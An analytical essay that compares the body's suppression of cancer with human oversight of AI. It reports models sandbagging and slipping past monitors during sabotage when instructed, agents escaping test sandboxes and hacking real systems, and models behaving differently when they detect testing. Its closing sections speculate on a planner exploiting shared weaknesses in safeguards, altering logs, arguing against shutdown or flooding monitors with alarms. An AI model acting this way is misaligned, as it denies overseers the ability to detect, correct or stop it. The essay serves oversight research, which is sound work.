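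None of the tumours had deleted both parental copies. *Immune Escape Mechanisms in Non Small Cell Lung Cancer* links this to natural killer cells, which can attack cells that show no MHC molecules. A tumour cell that shows all its MHC molecules risks attack by T cells, so losing half of them may be a compromise between the two dangers. Random deletion followed by selection is enough to produce it.

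### Could a gentler immune response work better?

If immune attack favours the cells that can hide from it, a stronger attack might sometimes make matters worse. Cancer doctors already face this problem with drugs. A high dose kills the sensitive cells and leaves any resistant ones with less competition for space and food. Adaptive therapy tries to avoid this by pausing treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. If resistance carries a disadvantage, such as slower growth, the sensitive cells then recover faster and crowd out the resistant ones. Doctors resume treatment when the tumour has grown back. In a pilot trial on advanced prostate cancer, patients treated this way went more than twice as long before their disease progressed, on much less of the drug, according to *When effective anticancer therapies are, in fact, destabilizing the tumor's Group Phenotypic Composition*.

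Thomas and colleagues suggest that bodies may have evolved to do something similar, which they call natural adaptive therapy. On this hypothesis, the immune system kills fewer cancer cells than it could, and the surviving visible cells keep the hidden ones from taking over. The tumour stays small for years, perhaps until the person dies of something else.

Suppose a tumour has a million cells, of which 1,000 are invisible to T cells. An attack that kills 99.9% of the visible cells leaves about 1,000 of each kind, so half the surviving tumour is invisible and has plenty of room to grow. An attack that kills only half of the visible cells leaves about 500,000 of them, and the invisible cells are still only 0.2% of the tumour. But if there were no invisible cells, the stronger attack would be clearly better, because it might eliminate the tumour.

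Restraint therefore makes more sense against large tumours than against small ones. By the earlier arithmetic, mutations will almost certainly have disabled a copy of any given gene many times over in a one-centimetre tumour, but there is less than a 1% chance that this has happened even once in a cluster of 1,000 cells. The best policy for a body would be to try to destroy a tiny cluster completely and switch to containment only after the tumour had grown. Nobody has shown that immune systems make this switch.

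The evidence for natural adaptive therapy is indirect. Thomas and colleagues point to the long equilibrium in mice and to the small, harmless cancers that doctors often find in autopsies of people who died of other causes. They also cite regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. Patients with many of these cells in their tumours do better in some studies and worse in others, which would be odd if the cells only helped the cancer. But these findings have other explanations. Immune restraint protects healthy tissue from attack, and tumours can exploit it without benefiting the body. Thomas and colleagues accept that any containment may be a side effect of immune traits that evolved for other purposes.

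Robert Schreiber, who co-led the mouse work on equilibrium, doubts that the immune system evolved to fight cancer. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state*, he argues that cancer mostly strikes people past reproductive age, so there was probably little pressure to evolve a defence. Thomas and colleagues would answer that some cancers do kill younger people, and that selection can still act on older people who help raise their grandchildren. Even so, this selection might be too weak to produce anything as finely tuned as an attack that is kept moderate.

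The experiment by Koebel and colleagues can't settle the matter either. It compared some immunity with almost none, whereas the hypothesis is about moderate immunity versus the strongest possible response. A better test would boost the immune response in mice whose tumours are in equilibrium and see whether hidden variants take over sooner. The answer would matter to patients because researchers have begun trials of immune-boosting drugs to prevent cancer in people at high risk. Thomas and colleagues think that boosting immunity could backfire in people with early growths, but they accept the risk for patients whose cancers are already life-threatening.

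### Cancers that outlive their hosts

When an ordinary cancer kills its host, it dies too, and the changes that helped it escape are lost. The next cancer has to start again from a normal cell, but successive AI models may not have to start over. A few cancers have avoided this loss by spreading between animals as living cells. Biologists have documented these transmissible cancers in only 11 species, according to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)*, although the true number is probably much higher. Nine of the species are invertebrates. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* estimates from mutations that one lineage in soft-shell clams is more than 200 years old.

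Transmissible cancers are an imperfect experiment because they face an obstacle that ordinary cancers don't. Animals normally reject tissue from other members of their species, as human patients reject transplanted organs, so any cancer that spreads between animals has to survive this rejection in every new host.

The Tasmanian devil, a meat-eating marsupial, has two such cancers. The older one, DFT1, began in a nerve-sheath cell of a single female, probably between 1982 and 1991, and researchers first recorded it in 1996. Devils pass it on when they bite each other in fights over food and mates. The tumours grow mainly on the face and kill nearly every animal that gets them. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that devil numbers fell by an average of 77% at nine infected sites. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression*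 puts the fall across the whole population at 68%.

DFT1 avoids rejection partly by displaying fewer MHC class I molecules. It inherited this method of hiding, whereas many lung cancers have to evolve a similar one for themselves. The second cancer, DFT2, began independently in a male, and biologists discovered it in 2014. It still displays MHC class I, as *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* notes, but it also spreads and kills, and it is unclear how. DFT2 infects males more often than females, possibly because the female immune system can recognise products of the tumour's Y chromosome.

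DFT1 succeeded without an unusual mutation rate. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* compared tumours from two distant places and found about as many differences between them as there can be within a single human cancer. DFT1 has an advantage over other cancers because it kept the changes that worked.

Devils have begun to respond to the disease. Some studies found that genes linked to cancer and immunity changed in frequency within four to six generations after it arrived, though another found no significant genetic difference across the animals' range. Biologists have seen a growing number of tumours shrink without treatment. Storfer and colleagues describe a study of how quickly devils became infected, in which interactions between the devil's genes and the tumour's explained about 32% of the variation, compared with 12% for the devil's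 genes alone and 8% for the tumour's alone. This suggests that the two are evolving in response to each other.

Researchers disagree about whether the epidemic has already slowed. A 2020 study estimated that each infected devil once passed DFT1 to about 3.5 others and now passes it to about one, which would mean the disease had stopped growing. Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024) argue in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* that the study's conclusions don't hold because it relied on wrongly identified mutations and flawed methods. Storfer and colleagues accept that the study overestimated the mutation rate but say a reanalysis gives the same decline.

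Early models predicted that DFT1 would drive devils to extinction. Storfer and colleagues now think this unlikely, based on two newer models that each cover 50 generations, or about 100 years. In the first, the disease died out in 57% of simulations, devils and disease coexisted in 22%, and the devils died out in 21%. In the second, devils have a 77% chance of survival, and they recover to about 60% of their former numbers in the runs where the disease also survives. In both models, a lineage descended from one cell has roughly a one-in-five chance of destroying its host species. Neither model estimates how much DFT2 adds to the danger.

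The canine transmissible venereal tumour has had far longer to adapt. It spreads between dogs mainly during sex, and every case descends from one animal. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs its history using DNA from 546 tumours. According to UA Magazine's summary of the paper, the cancer arose 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, probably in Asia, and spread around the world within the last 500 years, probably with the help of ships. *The changing global distribution and prevalence of canine transmissible venereal tumour* (Strakova and Murchison, 2014) reports, from a survey of vets and animal health workers, that it was established in at least 90 countries.

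This tumour also hides its MHC molecules while it grows, but most dogs eventually control it. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* reports that few tumour cells die for one to three months while the tumour grows, and that it then stops growing or shrinks. It rarely kills except in puppies and dogs with weak immune systems. *Transmission of canine transmissible venereal tumour between two dogs in the United Kingdom* describes two exceptions, pet dogs whose tumours spread and resisted treatment until vets had to put both down. Usually the dog survives, which gives the tumour plenty of time to spread to another dog.

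Both cancers benefit because their lineages don't have to start again in each host. DFT1 can kill one devil after another because each new tumour inherits the changes that worked in the last host, whereas an ordinary cancer with equally effective changes can kill only one host.

But the dog tumour also shows that a cancer with a longer history doesn't necessarily keep improving. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign that selection is still favouring new mutations in it, and most of the changes it has accumulated seem to have spread by chance. Baez-Ortega says in Oncology News Australia's *The curious tale of the cancer 'parasite' that sailed the seas* that the lineage is "steadily deteriorating", although it may take tens of thousands of years to disappear. He had expected dogs' immune systems to keep fighting it, so that only the strongest tumours passed to new hosts. The tumour has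 also depended on its hosts for repairs. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* reports that it has taken in mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, from the dogs it infected at least five times. The tumour's most useful adaptations probably came early, and it has relied on them since.

So far neither cancer has wiped out its host species. This offers limited reassurance, because a cancer that killed all its hosts would die with them, and biologists would probably never learn that it had existed. Insofar as the devils have evolved resistance, it is because the most vulnerable animals died before they could breed.

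## In which respects do AI systems already match or exceed their overseers?

AI systems already outperform people at some of the skills that oversight depends on, though they are still clearly worse at others. They can also plan, unlike the weak cells that make up even those cancers that have spread between animals for centuries.

### How far ahead can an AI work towards a goal?

The time horizon, which the nonprofit METR uses to compare AI models, is the closest thing to a measurement of an AI's foresight. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs each AI on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is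 50%.

An AI's time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

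In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length to find the point at which the model would fail half the time.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work, and horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. If it has even odds on a 16-hour task, it has four-to-one odds (80%) on a four-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. How much this matters for oversight depends on the consequences of failure. An AI needs to be very reliable at deceiving its overseers if one failed attempt would get it caught, but not if it can keep trying unnoticed.

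The growth of time horizons is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks were hardly any harder than two-minute ones, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

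METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, a computer can check the answers, and the people who set the human baseline times knew as little about each project as a new employee would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this makes the horizons badly misleading. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

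### Good engineering, poor judgement

METR has begun to test less tidy work too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results, published in November, on much longer tasks, some of which call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of these results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

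Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

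The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and left more than half of their AI credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the authors later found, the agents mostly added caveats instead of improving the research.

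Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from one model or its software. Stronger models have come out since, though.

An AI with these weaknesses would struggle to carry out a months-long plan against its overseers, because it would have to notice when an approach has failed and find another. But an AI with poor research judgement can still be highly skilled at narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

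### Can an AI talk its overseers round?

Oversight also depends on human judgement, which an AI might influence by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

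The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The persuaders also included "selected laypeople", who had performed best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Most of the persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

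| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the lead disappeared.

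The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation when it could write more, compared with 12 when its text was limited. People changed their minds more when it made more claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is worrying for oversight because an AI could persuade an overseer even when it is wrong.

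The effect extended to donations. After talking to either an AI or a canvasser, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The effects on attitudes faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A brief effect could still matter if an overseer has to make an important decision right after the conversation.

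These participants weren't trained overseers, and they had no reason to distrust the person or AI they were chatting with. An overseer can also set the terms of the conversation, such as a limit on how much the AI may write. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, so such a limit could remove much of its advantage.

### More code than people can review

People also have trouble checking an AI's work when there is a lot of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output, measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

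By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 number and human reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The company filled the gap with AI reviews, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

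He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after AI-authored work they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures would miss a flaw nobody had noticed yet, including one an AI had inserted on purpose. Even without a human review, someone may have looked at the code, because a developer usually asked for it.

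The company had newer code and larger AI budgets than most, so its figures may not be typical, but public software projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI. People there continued to review about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for who had submitted the code. But the review rate for "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors who rely heavily on automation, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

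Overseers could avoid this problem by accepting code only as fast as people can check it, but they would lose much of the speed that made the AI worth using. That is presumably why the company didn't.

### How fast are new models improving?

Some of an AI's adaptation happens between versions, when developers train a better model. In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. METR reached a different conclusion after examining the company's internal data from mid-August to late October, including results from unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the speedup could be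 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributes roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The unreleased models account for some of the difference from earlier estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi describes how the estimates rose. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 times, and a later document gave about 1.7. METR got 1.9 on the same kind of index after adding the newest internal models.

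METR's conclusion is less certain than it looks from a single number. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, which came from an informal poll in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers still control the process and use AI mostly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and stressed METR's view that AI cannot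 yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Faster development gives people less time to test each AI model before the next one arrives. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and some major models never get a published figure. Warnings can also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Faster development still differs from an AI adapting to its overseers, because people choose what to train and can use the same tools to build better safeguards.

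### What developers can see and stop

Overseers have a larger advantage in resources and access. They own or rent the computers an AI runs on and decide how much it can spend. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from about $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, but the company could have stopped paying at any time. AI agents can sometimes take more than people give them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. They still depend on hardware that people can switch off.

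Besides copying, testing and retraining a model, developers can restore an earlier version of it, which no immune system can do with a cell. They can also read every number inside the model, whereas a T cell can only detect the fragments on a cell's surface. But nobody can yet reliably tell what a large model will do by inspecting its weights. Developers can also lose control of a model if someone steals the weights or if they publish them.

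Because a model's weights are so hard to interpret, overseers rely heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working through a problem. Monitorability is how well overseers can read an AI's intentions from this reasoning and its actions. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation as calling the change "a substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

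These results show what Astra can do when told to hide, but they do not show that it hides unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and therefore thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But future models may be harder to read. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

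Astra behaves better than its predecessor, Sol, by OpenAI's own measures. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Sol did so in 48% of cases, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra in none.

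Because Astra is harder to monitor, fewer flags could mean that it misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, also reported that models often recognise when they are being tested, and that this makes them less likely to break rules covertly. A model that passes every test might therefore behave worse when it believes nobody is testing it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

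### Where an AI is ahead and where it is behind

A cancer cell is far behind its body in almost every part of capability. The verdict for today's AI systems is more mixed.

| Part of capability | AI against its overseers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Behind | People control the hardware and the budget |
| Foresight | Behind on open-ended projects; unknown on well-defined tasks longer than 16 hours | Agents judge their own progress poorly, and METR had too few long tasks |
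| Persuasion | Ahead in text conversations | The AI makes more claims than a person can, but loses its lead at human speed |
| Speed | Ahead in output; unknown in adapting to new safeguards | AI-written code is outgrowing human review, but people still direct the training of new models |
| Access | Behind, but the overseers' view is getting worse | Developers can copy, retrain or stop a model, but its written reasoning reveals less than before |

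## Which lessons from cancer suppression need a weaker opponent?

Bodies suppress cancer by several methods, each of which works only under certain conditions. Some of these conditions depend on the cancer cell being weak, so they would not hold for an AI that plans as well as its overseers. Others have little to do with strength. For example, a body can kill a healthy cell by mistake without much harm, and that would still be true if cells were much cleverer.

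### Stack many barriers

A cell usually has to lose several separate controls before it becomes a cancer. Aktipis and colleagues note that animals have evolved redundant checks on cell division, so a cell that gets past one check usually meets another.

Researchers worked out the mathematics of this before they could sequence genes. In 1953 C. O. Nordling suggested that a cancer cell results from seven successive mutations. Armitage and Doll (1954) tested the idea in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, using cancer deaths in England and Wales. Between the ages of 25 and 74, death rates from cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas rose with roughly the sixth power of age. By that rule, a 70-year-old is 64 (2⁶) times as likely as a 35-year-old to die of one of these cancers in a given year.

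If a cell's lineage must go through seven changes in a fixed order to become cancerous, the yearly risk of cancer rises with about the sixth power of age. Suppose each change has a small probability *u* of happening in any year. By age *t*, the chance that a particular change has happened is about *ut*, so the chance that the first six have all happened is about (*ut*)⁶. Six changes can happen in 720 orders and only one of them counts, so we divide by 720. The seventh change then has probability *u* of happening each year. The yearly risk for each starting cell is therefore about *u*⁷*t*⁶/720.

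Armitage and Doll acknowledged that the rule fitted cancers of the lung, breast and prostate badly. They attributed the mismatch to causes that vary over time, such as smoking and hormones, which is plausible but flexible enough to fit many patterns. Fewer than seven stages could produce the same curve if one of the changes became more likely with age. They also pointed out that deaths from some other diseases, including gastric ulcers, rise with age in a similar way, probably for a different reason.

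Even if the true number of stages is smaller, the formula shows why stacking barriers works so well against a weak opponent. The seven probabilities multiply, so a body that halved each of them would cut the risk by a factor of 128. But if every change became ten times as likely, the risk would rise ten-million-fold, provided it stayed small. A defence made of many barriers is therefore very sensitive to how easily the opponent gets past each one.

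Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how well it suits AI. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, so the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

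Real safeguards are likely to fall in between. Suppose an opponent breaches each of *n* barriers independently with probability *p*. The chance that it breaches them all is *p*ⁿ. If there is also a probability *c* of a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables every barrier at once, the overall chance that every barrier fails is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. The table illustrates this with invented values, *p* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001.

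| Number of barriers | Chance of a breach if barriers are independent | Chance with a common-cause failure added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 909 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

With four barriers, a one-in-a-thousand common cause makes a breach about 100,000 times more likely. After the second barrier, adding more hardly helps, and only reducing *c* can lower the risk much further.

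The barriers against cancer aren't fully independent either. A short stretch of DNA called CDKN2A carries the instructions for two proteins that support different defences. One helps the tumour suppressor RB stop cell division, and the other protects p53, the protein made by TP53, from being broken down. Deleting this stretch weakens both defences at once, as *The Yin and Yang-Like Clinical Implications of the CDKN2A/ARF/CDKN2B Gene Cluster* explains. According to *Molecular Alterations in Pancreatic Cancer*, 70–80% of pancreatic cancers lose the function of CDKN2A, and in about 40% of those cases both copies have been deleted. Cells lose CDKN2A by accident, and selection then favours them because both defences are weaker.

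### A common cause at three AI companies

In the summer of 2026, it emerged that precautions at three AI companies had failed because of one faulty test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all used the security firm Irregular to test how well their models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and models from all three companies broke into real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents its customers disclosed to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients.

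The fault also defeated more than one safeguard within each test. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI's model had been told that it had no internet access. When a fictional target's name happened to match a real website, the model attacked the website as if it were part of the exercise. The test's isolation failed, and so did any restraint the model might have shown towards real targets, because it had been told that it couldn't reach any. The isolation and the restraint therefore shouldn't be counted as two independent safeguards.

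In Pardesi and Dey (2026), *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, a spokesperson for Irregular says that Meta's case was neither an escape from the test environment nor a sophisticated attack. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software around it. In the formula, the shared test environment was a common cause, *c*, while OpenAI's agents got through a barrier by skill, which raises *p*.

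A capable planner could improve its odds of breaching each barrier. If it could breach each of four barriers half the time instead of one time in 100, it would breach them all about 6% of the time instead of once in 100 million. It could also look for a flaw that the barriers share, such as an administrator's password that unlocks all of them, whereas a tumour can find a shared flaw only by chance.

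Dung and Mai checked seven current safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and their analysis suggests that the techniques share many flaws. The three that are easiest to add to current training all rely on feedback about a model's behaviour, from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including capabilities that become extreme or jump suddenly, and models that pretend to share their developers' aims. At least these two conditions are more likely to arise with stronger AI.

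Some other pairs share fewer weaknesses. Debate has two AI systems argue before a human judge, while representation engineering alters the patterns of activity inside a model that accompany concepts such as honesty. Their only clear shared weakness is that both could fail if a model learns to behave well in training and then behaves differently in new situations. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument rather than experiment and call their analysis exploratory, so the exact number of shared weaknesses matters less than the method. Adding barriers still helps against a strong AI, but much less than the number of barriers suggests, and a new kind of barrier helps more than another copy of an old one.

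### Rely on signals that are hard to fake

A body's second method is to watch for signals that a cell can't easily fake. The protein fragments that a cell displays on MHC class I molecules are hard to fake because they are a byproduct of the ordinary breakdown of its proteins.

Hiding the display brings a different danger, because natural killer cells tend to attack cells that lack it. The immunologist Klas Kärre proposed this "missing self" rule in 1981. It explained why mice bred from two strains rejected bone marrow and tumours from their parents' strains. The transplanted cells carried nothing foreign, but they lacked the MHC molecules the mice had inherited from their other parent.

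*Paths taken towards NK cell–mediated immunotherapy of human cancer* gives a first-hand account of how Kärre's group tested the idea. The researchers treated mouse lymphoma cells with a chemical that causes mutations, then repeatedly killed the cells that still displayed MHC molecules. The surviving mutants displayed none. Natural killer cells could destroy these mutants but not the original cells, and healthy mice of the same strain rejected the mutants. The chemical had probably caused many other mutations that could have explained this, but the cells became resistant again when the researchers restored the MHC display.

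Even so, many cancers survive without the display. Malmberg, Sohlberg and colleagues (2017), in *Immune selection during tumor checkpoint inhibition therapy*, explain that a natural killer cell needs an activating signal from its target, as well as a missing display, before it attacks. They cite reports of lost MHC class I display in up to 80% of non-small cell lung cancers. That is twice the share of lung cancers in which McGranahan and colleagues found a deleted HLA gene, probably because cancers can also reduce the display without deleting genes.

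Some tumours even send a false signal. Healthy cells normally carry a molecule called HLA-E, which restrains many natural killer cells by binding to a receptor on them. Malmberg and colleagues note that some tumour cells make too much of it. If blind selection can produce a way to block an alarm, a planner that understands the alarm should be able to block it more easily.

An AI's chain of thought is a much weaker signal than MHC display because the AI writes it. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. Overseers could copy the natural killer cell's rule and stop any model whose reasoning is missing or unreadable. This would catch a model that stopped writing its reasoning, but not one that wrote a harmless account of a harmful plan. Such a model would be like a cancer cell that could choose to display only healthy fragments. The lesson therefore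 fails against a strong enough AI for any signal that the AI composes itself.

It may still work for signals the AI doesn't choose to give. Software outside the model can record every command the model runs, every connection it makes and how much computing power it uses. Overseers can also look at the model's internal activity. Dung and Mai think representation engineering could work at any level of capability, but they warn that a model that became deceptive early in training might evade the technique, and that training a model on what the technique finds might teach the model to hide better.

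Signals are also useful only if someone reads them. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the break-ins by Anthropic's models went back to April, but that the company discovered them only in late July. The Hugging Face case had prompted it to check its past tests. According to SC Media, two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusion. The evidence existed for months, and the models didn't need clever deception to keep people from seeing it.

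A more capable AI might alter the records too, if it could access them. The obvious precaution is to store them on a machine the AI can't write to. Whether the lesson holds then depends on what the AI can access, and only indirectly on how intelligent it is.

### Destroy on suspicion

The body can kill cells on weak evidence because it has so many of them. Aktipis and colleagues describe controlled cell death as a sensitive way to remove dangers such as infected, malformed or overgrowing cells. If a body of 30 trillion cells killed a million healthy ones by mistake, it would lose one cell in 30 million. Such mistakes do almost no harm in most tissues, but the brain is an exception because the body barely replaces the nerve cells there.

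Suppose a suspect cell or AI has probability *q* of being dangerous. Let *L* be the loss from destroying a harmless suspect and *H* the harm from sparing a dangerous one. The expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* from destroying the suspect and *qH* from sparing it, so destroying it is better when *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*). If a cancer does a million times as much harm as the loss of one cell, the body should kill any cell with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of starting one. If shutting down a harmless AI does a tenth as much harm as sparing a dangerous one, overseers should wait until the probability of danger passes about 9%.

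With an AI, the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the overseers shut down. A running copy is even more expendable than a cell, because they can start another in moments. Suppose an AI has a million sessions with users and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90 of the bad sessions but also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, raising about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, yet ending every flagged session would interrupt only about 1% of the work, a small loss for most uses.

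Withdrawing the whole model is far more disruptive than ending a single session. At the software company where AI came to write about 90% of the proposed code changes, a sudden withdrawal could stop much of the engineering work. But ending one session may not be enough, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If one copy misbehaves because of its training, the others may do the same in similar circumstances. Ending a session leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove the source of the problem the way killing a cancer cell removes that cell's mutations from the body.

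Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, and warn that a high tax encourages them to carry on unsafely. False alarms add to that tax, and they add more as a model becomes more useful, even if the model does no planning. An AI that plans could make matters worse by making itself hard to replace, arguing against its own shutdown, or setting off so many harmless alarms that its overseers raise their threshold. These are possibilities rather than observed strategies, but a cancer cell couldn't attempt any of them deliberately.

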